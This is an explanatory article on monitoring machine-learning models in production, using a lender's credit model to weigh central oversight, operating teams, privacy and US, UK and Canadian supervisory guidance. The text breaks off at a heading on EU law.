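# Monitoring AI models in production: central oversight, compliance, and the protection of user data and proprietary models

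## What monitoring involves and why its requirements conflict

Monitoring a machine-learning model means collecting and analysing data from it while it is in use, to judge whether it still works as intended. A machine-learning model is a program that derives its rules from examples, such as past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them, rather than from a programmer's instructions. It becomes a production model once its outputs affect real users or decisions. Banks use production models to grant credit and spot fraud, and retailers use them to recommend goods.

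Organisations want four things from monitoring: oversight independent of the team that built the model, automatic error detection, proof of legal compliance, and protection for personal data and for the model itself, which may be a trade secret. Protection conflicts with the other three because outside overseers need access, automatic detectors need data, and regulators need records. Every extra copy is another place from which details of a customer's income or a supplier's model can leak.

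Suppose a lender scores 40,000 loan applications a month with a credit model bought from a supplier. The model bases each score on the applicant's income, debts and payment history. The lender refuses anyone who scores below a cut-off.

### How a model fails without a software error

Conventional software monitoring tracks whether a service is running, how fast it responds and how often it returns errors. The lender's model can pass all those checks and still score people badly, because its behaviour depends on data as well as code. *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring* (Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi, 2022) describes four ways this happens: broken inputs, data drift, concept drift and poor results for one group of users.

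Broken inputs do damage because a model accepts almost any number and returns a prediction, whereas many programs stop when they receive unexpected data. If a data feed switches a measurement from feet to yards, the model keeps returning predictions, but they are wrong. In one credit-scoring case, the US credit bureau Equifax changed the code on 17 March 2022 on a server that calculates facts about borrowers, such as whether a person has ever been 60 days late on a credit card. Some of those calculations then used a fixed date instead of the current one. In a consent order against the company, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2025) found that the error lasted until 8 April and lowered the scores of more than 600,000 people by 10 points or more. Thousands may have received worse credit terms. The error was in Equifax's code, so the lenders that bought the scores could not have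 found it by checking their own software.

Data drift is a change over time in a model's inputs or outputs. If the lender starts to advertise to students, its model will score people unlike those in its training data. In the simplest case, the distribution of applicants' data, *p(x)*, changes, while *p(y|x)*, the probability of outcome *y* (repaid or defaulted) given data *x*, stays the same. Concept drift is a change in *p(y|x)*. After a rise in interest rates, for instance, people with the same incomes and debts as last year's applicants may default more often. The applications and scores look the same as before, so checking only inputs and outputs will miss the change.

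To detect concept drift, a team needs ground-truth labels, the real outcomes against which it can score the model's predictions. *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2020) notes that labels arrive almost immediately in internet advertising but are expensive, unreliable or late in many other applications. A borrower may take a year or more to default, and the lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Teams therefore use the model's inputs and outputs as a proxy for performance, comparing live data with a baseline of reference data, often drawn from the training set.

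A proxy metric such as a lender's conversion rate can mislead. In the third quarter of 2025, the conversion rate at Upstart, a US lending marketplace that underwrites with machine learning, fell from 23.9% to 20.6%, although applications had reached their highest level in over three years. According to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025), executives said the model had tightened credit on signs of economic stress, and the chief executive conceded that it was "overreacting". The company's technology chief attributed the swing partly to real volatility and partly to the model's design and sampling variance. Nobody reported a software fault. An alarm on the conversion rate could have caught the fall, but it could not have separated the economy's effect from the model's.

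A good average can hide poor results for one group. If the lender's model misjudges 10% of applicants, and its error rate then doubles to 20% for a group that makes up 5% of them, the overall rate rises only to 10.5%. That rise could be mistaken for seasonal variation, but 200 more people in the group get a wrong decision every month. To find the problem, the lender has to know who belongs to the group, which may mean holding data on ethnicity, sex or age that applicants would rather not share.

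### The six stages

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) divides monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. Each stage handles different data, so the question of who may see that data arises separately at each one.

In the define stage, the lender decides what counts as normal. It chooses its measures, writes rules for valid data (no negative incomes, for example), picks a baseline and sets the thresholds that will trigger an alarm. It does this using old data, either a sample from the training set or live records from a period when the model worked well. If the lender bought the model, the supplier holds the training set, so the lender may have to rely on data from its own first months of use instead.

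Observation brings in most of the personal data. The lender's systems copy each request, which contains the applicant's details, and each response, which contains the score. They also record technical readings such as response times, and months later they add the repayment record.

Detection uses those records to flag possible problems. Klaise and colleagues distinguish outlier detection, which tests whether a single application falls outside the range of the training data, from drift detection, which tests whether two samples come from the same distribution. Both require a baseline and either inputs or scores, but neither requires repayment data. Checking accuracy does, because someone must match each score to the outcome of the same loan.

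Notification means sending the finding to people as an alert, a report or a dashboard. The data are mostly summary figures, such as a fall in approvals among applicants under 25, but more people see them than see the raw records.

In analysis, by contrast, an investigator looking for the cause of the fall opens the logs, picks out the under-25s and reads individual cases. The investigator may also want to know which inputs pushed the scores down, and that is information about the inside of the model.

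The response may be to repair a data feed, return to an earlier version of the model, restrict its use or retrain it. Retraining uses recent applicants' records to produce a new model. If only the supplier can do this, the lender has to send it those records or something derived from them.

### What practitioners asked for

Shergadwala and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners individually, asking what they used machine-learning models for, why those uses needed monitoring, which aspects of monitoring they needed, and what an ideal monitoring framework would look like and tell them. The interviewees either built monitoring tools or needed them, in areas including finance, healthcare, hiring and online retail. They averaged 2.7 years of experience in the field, and the researchers classed four as experts, five as intermediate and four as beginners. The researchers treated phrases such as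 "need to" and "it would be great if" in the interview notes as signs of a requirement, and words such as "hard" and "risky" as signs of a challenge.

Interviewees wanted an organisation to oversee its models centrally, so that it would not depend on the person or team that had created each one. They wanted software to automate the search for errors, which people used to carry out and document by hand. The monitoring system should alert and advise, they said, but people should decide whether to retrain a model. They also wanted help with managing risk and satisfying regulators. Those who spoke about fairness checks linked them to regulation and fines, especially at banks. Finally, interviewees asked for protection of the personal information in training data and the intellectual property in the models.

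The request for confidentiality conflicted with the others in the interviewees' own work. A vendor that hosts a monitoring service needs its clients to send it their data. One interviewee said that privacy worries led clients to keep the data in their own private cloud, which "adds a lot of challenges for monitoring". Others thought that the tools might have to run on the client's premises, where an outside vendor would find them harder to maintain. Shergadwala and colleagues point out that a monitoring tool can read a model's production logs without running the model, so the vendor needs no copy of the model, although the logs still contain the applicants' data.

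Thirteen interviews can show that these wishes exist but not how common they are, and the paper does not report how many interviewees voiced each of the four. Two of its three authors, Shergadwala and Kenthapadi, worked for Fiddler AI, a company that sells model monitoring. The interviewees' call for a fully managed monitoring service favors that business. Their complaints about privacy deserve more trust because they count against sending data to an outside vendor. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025), a later survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries, supports some of these findings. Of those surveyed, 70% had met problems with models in production, most often with the quality of the predictions, and respondents again complained of alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring alarms that go off too often.

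### The NIST report of 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gathered a wider set of opinions. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report that NIST numbers AI 800-4, drew on three workshops in April and May 2025. One brought together 33 people from federal agencies, another 26 outside experts, and the third 157 participants from a consortium that NIST runs. The team also reviewed the literature, starting with 23 papers and ending with 87. Reviewers sorted the workshop remarks and the excerpts from papers into six categories of monitoring, each with a guiding question:

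- Functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- Operational: does its infrastructure deliver a steady service?
- Human factors: is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs of high quality?
- Security: can it withstand attack and misuse?
- Compliance: does it follow the relevant laws and rules?
- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

For the lender, tracking drift in applicants' incomes is functional monitoring, detecting server failures is operational monitoring, and testing for unlawful discrimination is compliance monitoring.

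Under functionality, Rao and colleagues report two obstacles that the lender also faces, missing ground-truth data and the difficulty of detecting drift. Participants also lacked trusted standards for what to measure and how. Compliance made up a relatively small share of the workshop remarks and of the literature, but one participant asked how anyone could trust a company's internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures were so common. It remained unclear who should do the monitoring.

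Monitoring may itself infringe privacy and security, a barrier that cut across all six categories. A participant asked how to judge a system's reliability from its logs while preserving privacy. Rao and colleagues cite a warning from research on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, that timestamps and activity details in an incident report could identify a user even if the agent's identifier reveals nothing about that person. They also cite a trade-off between privacy and granularity, because the more detail an analyst can see, the more it may expose about individuals. Some tools address this by releasing only aggregated results. Others assume that all the data will stay inside the organisation that develops or uses the system, which is not the case when an outside company does the monitoring.

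The NIST report catalogues expert opinion and does not measure how often privacy concerns stop or weaken a monitoring project. It mainly covers generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content, although Rao and colleagues consider the concepts relevant to other kinds of machine learning. The privacy problem applies largely unchanged to a credit model.

### Six parties to one credit model

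Six parties each have something to learn from monitoring the lender's credit model and something to protect. The lender's operating team runs the model from day to day, and a separate central oversight function oversees all of the lender's models. The model supplier built and sold the model. The monitoring supplier, another outside company, receives and analyses the lender's monitoring data. The other two parties are the regulator and the applicant.

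| Party | Wants to see | Wants to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Operating team | Live inputs, scores, repayments and the causes of alarms | Its own mistakes, at least until it has fixed them |
| Central oversight function | The purpose, limits and results of every model, without relying on the operating team's account | Review findings, from competitors and the public |
| Model supplier | How its model performs on the lender's applicants | The model's internal workings and training data |
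| Monitoring supplier | A full stream of inputs, scores and outcomes | Its detection methods |
| Regulator | Individual decisions, results by group and proof that checks took place | The details of its investigations |
| Applicant | The reason for a refusal and any errors in the data behind it | Income, debts and personal traits, from anyone who does not need them |

The fall in approvals among applicants under 25 shows how these requirements conflict. To find out whether the model treats these applicants unfairly, the central oversight function needs their records, which they supplied to get a loan, not to assist an inquiry. It would also like to know which inputs moved the scores, but the model supplier regards that as a trade secret. If the lender brings in the monitoring supplier, another company receives 40,000 applicants' records a month with their scores, and a skilled outsider might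 use these to build a working copy of the model. The lender could delete its records early to protect applicants, but it would then be unable to tell a regulator two years later why it refused a particular person.

People disagree about how far each interest should give way, and much of the disagreement is about facts: whether independent reviewers find errors that builders miss, how much software can detect on its own, what a lender can detect without individual records, and whether people can check a model they are not allowed to see. Supporters of central oversight argue that no team should evaluate its own work. Supporters of the operating team answer that the people who run a model every day know its data best and can act on a fault soonest. Those who put accountability first want complete records, so that a regulator can reconstruct any decision. Those who put privacy first want organisations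 to collect as little personal data as possible, because nobody can steal or misuse data that was never collected. Model suppliers want to keep the model secret even from those who monitor it, arguing that access that lets someone check the model may also let them copy it.

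## Who should oversee a deployed model: a central function or the team that runs it

The team that runs a lender's credit model is well placed to notice a fault in it, but may also have reasons to overlook one. Almost everyone wants oversight to be shared, though they disagree about who should decide what counts as a failure, who should be told about it and who may switch the model off.

US banks have faced these questions for decades. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, was the main text until April 2026, when the supervisors replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance is shorter and puts less weight on where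 in the organisation the people who check models work.

### The case for a central function

Supporters of central oversight argue that the team running a model may have a conflict of interest. Suppose a lender pays its head of lending a bonus based on the value of loans granted, and an error in a data feed begins to inflate credit scores. Approvals rise and the quarter's results look good, but the defaults arrive a year later. Until then, nobody in the lending division has a motive to investigate. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that business users are less likely to question a result that favours them, tend to examine only the parts of a model that affect their own results or pay, and may take good outcomes as proof that the model is safe.

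McGregor and Hostetler (2023) argue in *Data-Centric Governance* that people who verify a system they built tend to change the requirements to match what the system can do. If product managers verify it instead, commercial interests usually take priority, because those managers are closer to the revenue and want fewer restrictions.

Staff turnover is a more obvious problem. The practitioners whom Shergadwala and colleagues interviewed wanted oversight to continue after a model's creator left. If the only analyst who knows that a blank income field means "self-employed" resigns, a successor may treat the blank as zero. SR 11-7 therefore called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works and what its limits are. Because a central reviewer is unfamiliar with the model, they will soon find out whether the documentation is good enough.

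Central oversight also makes different teams' reports comparable. Haakman, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *AI Lifecycle Models Need To Be Revised*, interviewed 17 people at ING, a global bank based in the Netherlands. Data science teams did most of the monitoring, using dashboards they had built or heavily customised themselves. The bank had no standard metrics for monitoring, and the researchers found no monitoring platform in use across the whole organisation. Each team's dashboard may have served it well, but a board looking for the bank's worst-performing model would have had to compare figures that measured different things.

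Some risks are visible only across several models. Suppose the lender's credit, fraud and credit-limit models all use data from the same credit bureau. An error at the bureau, like Equifax's in 2022, moves a key reading on each model by 1.5 standard deviations. Each team has set its alarm at 2, so no alarm goes off. If the three readings normally fluctuate independently, the standard deviation of their average is smaller by a factor of √3, so the error moves the average by 1.5 × √3, or about 2.6, of its own standard deviations. Someone monitoring that average with the same threshold would have had an alarm. SR 11-7 called for banks to assess their models together as well as individually because models can share data, assumptions and methods.

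### Effective challenge and the three lines of defence

The central idea of SR 11-7 is effective challenge, meaning critical review of a model by objective, informed people who can get it changed. Effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

Reviewers have better incentives when they are separate from the developers and have no stake in whether the model passes. Pay and performance reviews can help if they reward the quality of the criticism. The Federal Reserve and OCC said separate reporting lines could support independence, but supervisors were to judge it "by actions and outcomes". Developers and users could do some of the validation (verifying that a model performs as intended), provided that an independent party reviewed that work critically and carried out further checks.

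Competent reviewers have enough technical skill to find a weakness and enough knowledge of the business to see that it matters. They may learn from the developer but should not rely on the developer alone. To have influence, reviewers need explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings, and they must report to someone with enough standing to have problems fixed. The best evidence of influence is a record of models that the bank changed after a review.

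Banks often assign these duties through "three lines of defence". The first line is the people who run the business and take its risks, in this case the operating team and its managers. The second is an independent risk function that sets limits and challenges the first line, and the lender's central oversight function belongs here. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two do their jobs. SR 11-7 divided responsibility among ownership, controls and compliance and gave internal audit a separate role, though it did not use the phrase "three lines of defence". OCC standards in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) similarly set out distinct duties for front line units, independent risk management and internal audit.

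When approvals among applicants under 25 fall, the lender's operating team looks for the cause and the central function decides whether the explanation is good enough. Months later, internal audit checks whether the central function asked for the evidence in time and followed up on the answer. Under SR 11-7, auditors should not repeat the validation, and any who helped with it should not assess the bank's overall framework for managing model risk.

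### How to build central oversight

The first requirement is a model inventory, a register of every model with its use, owner and limits. SR 11-7 asked for one firm-wide register, kept by a named party, that included models still in development and those recently retired. It also suggested what to record. An entry for the lender's credit model, with invented details, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
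|---|---|
| Model | Personal-loan credit score, version 3.2, bought from the model supplier |
| Purpose | Estimate the chance that an applicant will default within 12 months |
| Use | Scores about 40,000 applications a month; applicants below the cut-off are refused |
| Restrictions | Not for business loans; not validated for people with less than two years of credit history |
| Inputs | Income and debts from the application form; payment history from one credit bureau |
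| Output goes to | Loan decisions; the credit-limit model |
| Model owner | Head of personal lending |
| Validator | A named analyst in the central oversight function |
| Materiality | High |
| Condition | In use; fall in approvals among under-25s under investigation |
| Last updated | 3 March 2026 |
| Validation | Completed January 2026; next due January 2027 |
| Exceptions to policy | Supplier withholds the model's code; validator relied on tests of inputs and outputs |

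If the credit bureau reports a fault, the central function can search the inventory's "inputs" field and find every affected model within minutes. The "restrictions" field guards against using a sound model for the wrong purpose. SR 11-7 treated such misuse as one of the two main sources of model risk, alongside errors in the model itself. The lender's advertising to students will attract applicants with short credit histories, for whom nobody has validated the model. A drift detector would flag the change in applicants, but staff would need the inventory to see that the new applicants fell outside the model's approved use.

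A central function cannot examine every model equally closely, so it ranks them by materiality, meaning how much depends on each one. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and other supervisors base materiality on a model's purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the portfolio it affects. Reviewers consider materiality together with inherent risk, which comes from the model's complexity, assumptions and data. If the lender approves 60% of its 40,000 monthly applicants for an average of $8,000 each, the credit model governs $192 million of new loans a month. A model that picks the subject line of a marketing email may be just as complex, but it is far less material. If a bank deems a model immaterial, SR 26-2 allows oversight to consist of listing the model, monitoring its performance and watching for changes that would make it material.

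The central function and the model's owner also need to agree on thresholds before launch. SR 11-7 required a bank to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop a model whose results consistently fell outside "predetermined thresholds of acceptability". Suppose the credit model predicts that 4% of 5,000 borrowers in one score band will default within a year. If the prediction is right and the borrowers default independently, the observed rate will fall between about 3.5% and 4.5% in 95% of cases. The lender would need to explain a rate of 5%. Because defaults take months to appear, the lender might also set an early-warning limit on payments missed in the first 90 days. SR 11-7 recommended such measures but still required a full comparison of predictions with outcomes later.

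The timing matters because people find it easy to excuse a bad number once they have seen it. McGregor and Hostetler add that teams who delay setting numerical requirements tend to settle on whatever the available data can measure and their chosen design can achieve.

An organization also has to decide who receives alerts. In an example by McGregor and Hostetler, a team has built software that listens for the spoken phrase that activates a voice assistant. When incoming speech starts to differ from the test data, the software emails the verification team rather than the engineers. The verifiers find that the engineering and test data lack certain accents and tell the people in charge of the data, who build more varied datasets from speech the software has already collected. Sending every alert to a central team, though, would overwhelm it and delay simple repairs. The lender could send data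 feed failures straight to the operating team and breaches of an agreed threshold to both groups at once. A breach still unresolved after five working days would go to the chief risk officer.

Loan officers' overrides, in which they ignore or reverse the model's result, are another useful signal. SR 11-7 asked banks to record the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden decisions turned out, since frequent or consistently successful overrides suggest that the model needs revision. The operating team sees these cases first, but the bank needs a central record to see that officers in different branches are correcting the same mistake.

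Finally, somebody needs the power to stop the model. SR 11-7 gave control staff authority to restrict a model's use and called for rejecting models whose deficiencies were too severe to fix. This power means little without a fallback. If an underwriter can assess 20 applications a day, or 400 in a working month, the lender would need 100 underwriters to handle the model's 40,000 monthly applications, and it is unlikely to have them available. It would be more realistic to restrict the model, for example by sending only applicants under 25 to human underwriters or by returning to the previous version. Managers can safely ignore a threat to shut down all lending, so the central function should agree on these options with the operating team before they are needed.

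### Test data that the builders never see

McGregor and Hostetler would also give the people who test a model control of some of the data. They divide the work among a product team that sets the requirements, a data team that collects the data, a solution team that builds the system and a verification team that tests it. The data team prepares separate evaluation data for the verification team, which keeps it hidden from the solution team. The solution team submits a finished model and gets back a result with too little detail for them to work out what was in the test.

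The reason for this secrecy is that a team that compares many versions of a model on the same test data will tend to choose one that was lucky on those data, even if it never trains on them. Suppose the lender tests 20 versions on 2,000 old loans, and each version has a true error rate of 10%. The measured error rate of any one version has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 2,000), or about 0.67 percentage points. If the versions make independent mistakes, the best of the 20 will on average have a measured error rate of 8.75%, about 1.87 standard deviations below the true rate, and the lender would expect an improvement that does not exist. Real versions resemble one another, so the effect would be smaller, but it grows with every further round of testing.

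Machine-learning competitions show how a familiar test can mislead. In 2015, a research team used several sham accounts to query the private test set of ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition contest, and tuned its model to the answers. The organisers banned the researchers. Familiar tests can also mislead when nobody cheats. In Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, teams built software to spot manipulated videos. The entry that ranked first on videos made by Facebook scored about 83% on them but only about 57% on videos from real users, where it fell to 905th place. The entry that ranked first on the real users' videos scored about 65% on them, and had ranked fourth on Facebook's videos with about 82%. Scores dropped both because the kind of video changed and because the data were new to the models, so the results support testing on realistic data that the builders have not seen but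 do not isolate the benefit of secrecy.

*Data-Centric Governance* is otherwise a position paper. It compares two fictional companies, one that follows its advice and prospers and another that ignores it and fails, which illustrates the argument but doesn't test it. The lender could still try the proposal at little expense. The central function could set aside a random sample of repaid and defaulted loans, withhold it from both the model supplier and the operating team, and use it to score each new version of the model. It would have to refresh the sample as applicants changed, and it would hold one more copy of borrowers' records.

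### The case for the operating team

Those who would leave oversight with the operating team argue that interpreting a figure requires knowing where it came from. When the average age of the lender's applicants drops in a single week, a central analyst sees drift, but the operating team knows that an advertising campaign for students began on Monday. ING's data scientists told Haakman and colleagues that the choice of performance metrics depended heavily on the problem and required knowledge of the business, the data and the algorithm. This was one reason the bank found it hard to set common standards. The teams' self-built dashboards, which look disorderly to executives, may differ simply because a fraud model and a model that predicts server failures need different measures.

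Independent reviewers may also lack the necessary skill. At ING, a specialised team separate from the developers assessed the risk of every kind of model. When machine learning arrived, the team did not at first have the expertise to evaluate the new models with confidence. Unqualified review can do harm, because managers may become less careful after an approval that means little. SR 11-7 also acknowledged the value of local knowledge. It described users as a source of productive feedback with a strong interest in models that work, and held the model's owner accountable for its use and performance.

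Speed matters as much as knowledge. The lender scores about 1,300 applications a day. If a data feed starts reporting monthly income as annual income, an engineer on the operating team might repair it in an hour. If the engineer had to wait a week for a central committee to approve the change, the model would score more than 9,000 applications using the faulty feed. Supporters of the operating team therefore want the people who receive an alarm to have the authority to act on it.

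Those who favour oversight by the team that runs the model can point to an established practice in software. In a 2006 interview, Amazon's technology chief, Werner Vogels, described the company's approach as "you build it, you run it". Developers at Amazon operated the services they had written and dealt with failures themselves. Engineers who expect to be woken at night by a fault have good reason to prevent it, and they can apply what they learn from it directly to the next version. Developers lose that incentive and direct experience when a separate department runs their software. Machine learning can add further handovers during development. At ING, one group sometimes developed a model in Python and another rewrote it in Java for production. Each handover can introduce an error that the original developers would recognise but their successors would miss.

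Central oversight also takes time from the people it oversees. An IT manager at ING complained that staff spent "70% percent of the time" writing documents to show that their code complied with the rules. That is one person's estimate and probably an exaggeration, but the researchers heard from others too that the documentation took too long. They also found that ING's teams valued documents for passing on knowledge and reproducing results, so the complaint is strongest against paperwork that only the reviewer reads.

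Supporters of a central function can accept most of this and still object that a team's speed and knowledge help only if it wants to find the fault. An engineer who gets woken at night by a crash has a strong reason to fix it, but nobody is woken when a model approves too many loans. The case for the operating team is therefore very strong for broken feeds and failed servers. It is weaker for errors that develop slowly or make money, and for harm to a small group of applicants, because the team may feel no pressure to act. Knowing whether independent reviewers actually catch those errors requires evidence, not just an argument about incentives.

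### Shared tools, local judgement

Large technology companies have reached a partial compromise by building shared monitoring tools and letting each team decide how to use them. Uber's Michelangelo platform, which the company described in 2017, gave its teams a common system for preparing data and for training, deploying and monitoring models. Michelangelo could record a share of a model's predictions, later compare them with actual outcomes, such as meal delivery times, and plot the error over time. Teams could set alerts on the results, but the platform could not determine how much delay customers would tolerate.

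LinkedIn's health assurance system is similar. As part of the company's shared machine-learning platform, it tracks metrics such as response times and drift in models' inputs, so that each team does not have to write its own monitoring code. Model owners remain responsible for interpreting alerts and deciding how to respond.

Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor offers other companies the same division of labour. A customer that runs a model on Amazon's cloud can have the service capture requests and responses. The service calculates statistics from a baseline dataset and suggests constraints, such as requiring that a certain field never be empty. Scheduled jobs then check live data against the constraints and report violations. The customer chooses the baseline, edits the constraints and decides who receives the alarms. If the lender picked an unusually good year for loans as its baseline, the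 software would compare every later month with that year without warning that the baseline was unusual.

A shared platform does more to make models comparable than to resolve conflicts of interest. It can show the board every model on one screen, with metrics calculated the same way, and it keeps a team's records in place when people leave. But a team can still set a threshold so loose that nothing ever crosses it. To prevent that, someone outside the team has to approve the threshold or at least be able to see it, which the platform makes much easier.

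ING's teams had built useful monitoring tools, but adapting them for colleagues took more engineering work than they could justify. Each model had its own monitoring requirements, and the tools had to control who could see which data. Without those controls, a central dashboard for all models can also expose every team's customer data.

### What changed in the United States in April 2026

SR 26-2, issued by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), keeps effective challenge. Reviewers still need expertise, enough independence to remain objective and the standing to bring about change, and they still review a model from development through to monitoring in production. The supervisors have cut much of the detail about how a bank should achieve this.

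On independence, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies now state that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the new guidance with SR 11-7, this is a notable shift from SR 11-7's detailed treatment of reporting lines, pay and the authority to challenge developers. The new guidance also drops the explicit power of control staff to restrict a model and the expectation of a review at least once a year. It describes keeping a model inventory as a common industry practice, whereas under SR 11-7 banks "should" keep one.

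The change has a reasonable defence. Under SR 11-7, supervisors were already supposed to judge independence by its results, and a separate department that approves everything is not independent in practice. Orrick reports complaints that the old guidance was being applied more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. A lender with only two statisticians might do better to have each check the other's work than to hire a third who understands neither model. But an outsider can check a reporting line quickly, whereas judging the rigour of a review takes time and skill. Even a rigorous review has no effect if the validator reports to the head of lending and is overruled. Under SR 26-2, banks should address conflicting incentives between development and validation groups, but they can choose how.

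The supervisors have also reduced the pressure to comply. SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is narrower, ruling out criticism only for non-compliance "alone". A footnote to SR 26-2 supports the narrower reading, because it preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner can therefore no longer object solely because a bank has no independent validators, and would have to connect their absence to an unsafe practice. This probably gives validators less influence inside a bank, because they can still argue that a model is wrong but can no longer simply argue that the examiner will ask about it.

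Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate supervisory criticism, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks.

The new guidance also has a narrower scope. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks with heavy exposure to model risk. The lender in the example makes $192 million of loans a month, or about $2.3 billion a year, so it would probably fall far below that threshold even if it were a bank. The guidance also limits the definition of a model to "complex" quantitative methods, excluding simple arithmetic in spreadsheets. SR 11-7 had singled out user-built spreadsheets as particularly prone to model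 risk.

The largest omission is generative and agentic AI, which the agencies exclude as "novel and rapidly evolving". They expect banks to choose suitable controls for it through their general risk management. Traditional statistical models and other machine learning remain in scope. If a lender used an AI agent to read loan applicants' payslips and pass their incomes to a credit model, the guidance would cover the model but not the agent, even though an error by the agent would corrupt the score.

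In April the agencies promised to fill part of the gap with a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, said the request was planned for "the near future". The agencies do not appear to have published it as of early December 2026. But regulators had begun to ask banks about AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report relayed in June by PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

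The OCC then acted on its own, issuing *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026) on 4 November. The document introduced a framework to help OCC examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, for which the US government has adopted the term "super intelligence". The OCC describes the framework as more applicable to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It ranks uses by what could go wrong and how much a system can do unaided, regardless of the system's technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may therefore deserve more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

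The OCC's framework includes many of the older tools. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may keep an inventory that links each system to its owner and its monitoring arrangements, and may record in advance when a system needs human review or suspension. The independence of testing may vary with the importance of the use. These practices are optional, since the framework creates no expectations or requirements for banks. A bank can use the framework to see what an examiner might ask, but it does not specify whether a central function or the operating team should have the answer.

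State authorities have been more active. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners to use. A week later, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that state attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

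### The United Kingdom and Canada

British and Canadian supervisors have stayed stricter about independence and have not excluded newer forms of AI. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, set out five principles in its supervisory statement SS1/23. They cover model identification and classification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the harm from a weak model. Firms must also make a named senior manager responsible for the overall framework. Because that person is accountable to the regulator, the central function has a powerful ally when a business unit resists.

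Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published a new version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Until then, deposit-taking institutions follow the 2017 version. The new guideline extends to insurers and other federally regulated institutions, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning.

| | SR 11-7 (US) | SR 26-2 (US) | SS1/23 (UK) | E-23 (Canada) |
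|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | April 2011 to April 2026 | Since April 2026 | Since May 2024 | From May 2027 |
| Main audience | Banks of all sizes, in proportion to their use of models | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks and similar firms with approval to use their own models to calculate capital | All federally regulated financial institutions |
| Independent review | Expected; judged by actions and outcomes | Enough to maintain objectivity; structure secondary | One of five principles | Expected, in proportion to risk |
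| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned; broad definition of a model | Excluded | Not excluded | Included through the definition of a model |

None of the four is a statute, and all let a bank spend less effort on less important models. They differ in what a bank must be ready to explain. If a British bank within the scope of SS1/23 let its developers validate their own credit model, it would have to justify the departure to the PRA. A large American bank that did the same could reply that its reviews were rigorous, and the examiner would have to show otherwise. A bank that operates in New York, London and Toronto may find it simpler to keep one independent validation team for all three than to let its American developers validate their own models.

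## The case for complete records that regulators can inspect

An independent validator, or a regulator investigating damage a year later, can examine only the records that someone has kept. European Union law will require the makers and users of high-risk AI systems to keep and analyse records and to report serious harm. US rules have more gaps and depend on who runs the model and what it does.

### Why regulators want records

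Suppose the lender refuses an applicant in March and she complains in October. By then the supplier has updated the model, she has paid off a credit card and the lender has changed its cut-off. Scoring her again in October will not show why she was refused in March, so the lender needs her data from the day of the decision, the version of the model that scored her and the cut-off it applied.

Records also help an authority work out who deserves a remedy. Counting the people harmed by Equifax's 2022 coding error meant comparing the wrong scores with the right ones, which would have been impossible if Equifax had kept neither the scores nor the data behind them. Good records can also clear a company. In 2019 customers accused Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the Apple Card, of giving women lower credit limits than men. The New York State Department of Financial Services examined underwriting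 data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

Some harms can be seen only by looking at many decisions together. Suppose 4,000 of the lender's monthly applicants are under 25, and their approval rate falls from 55% to 48% from one month to the next. That is 280 more refusals, each of which might look reasonable to someone reading the file. But the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 percentage points, so a fall of 7 points is very unlikely to be chance. A regulator with only a handful of complaints cannot run that test. To learn whether other lenders using the same model saw the same fall, the regulator also needs records from those lenders that cover the same measures, calculated in the same way.

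Testing a model before release cannot replace records of how it behaves in production. Rao and colleagues note that these tests mostly take place in controlled settings, and that even rigorous ones have not always predicted how a system performs in use. They also list the lack of shared information about incidents as an obstacle to every kind of monitoring.

### What EU law requires, and from whom

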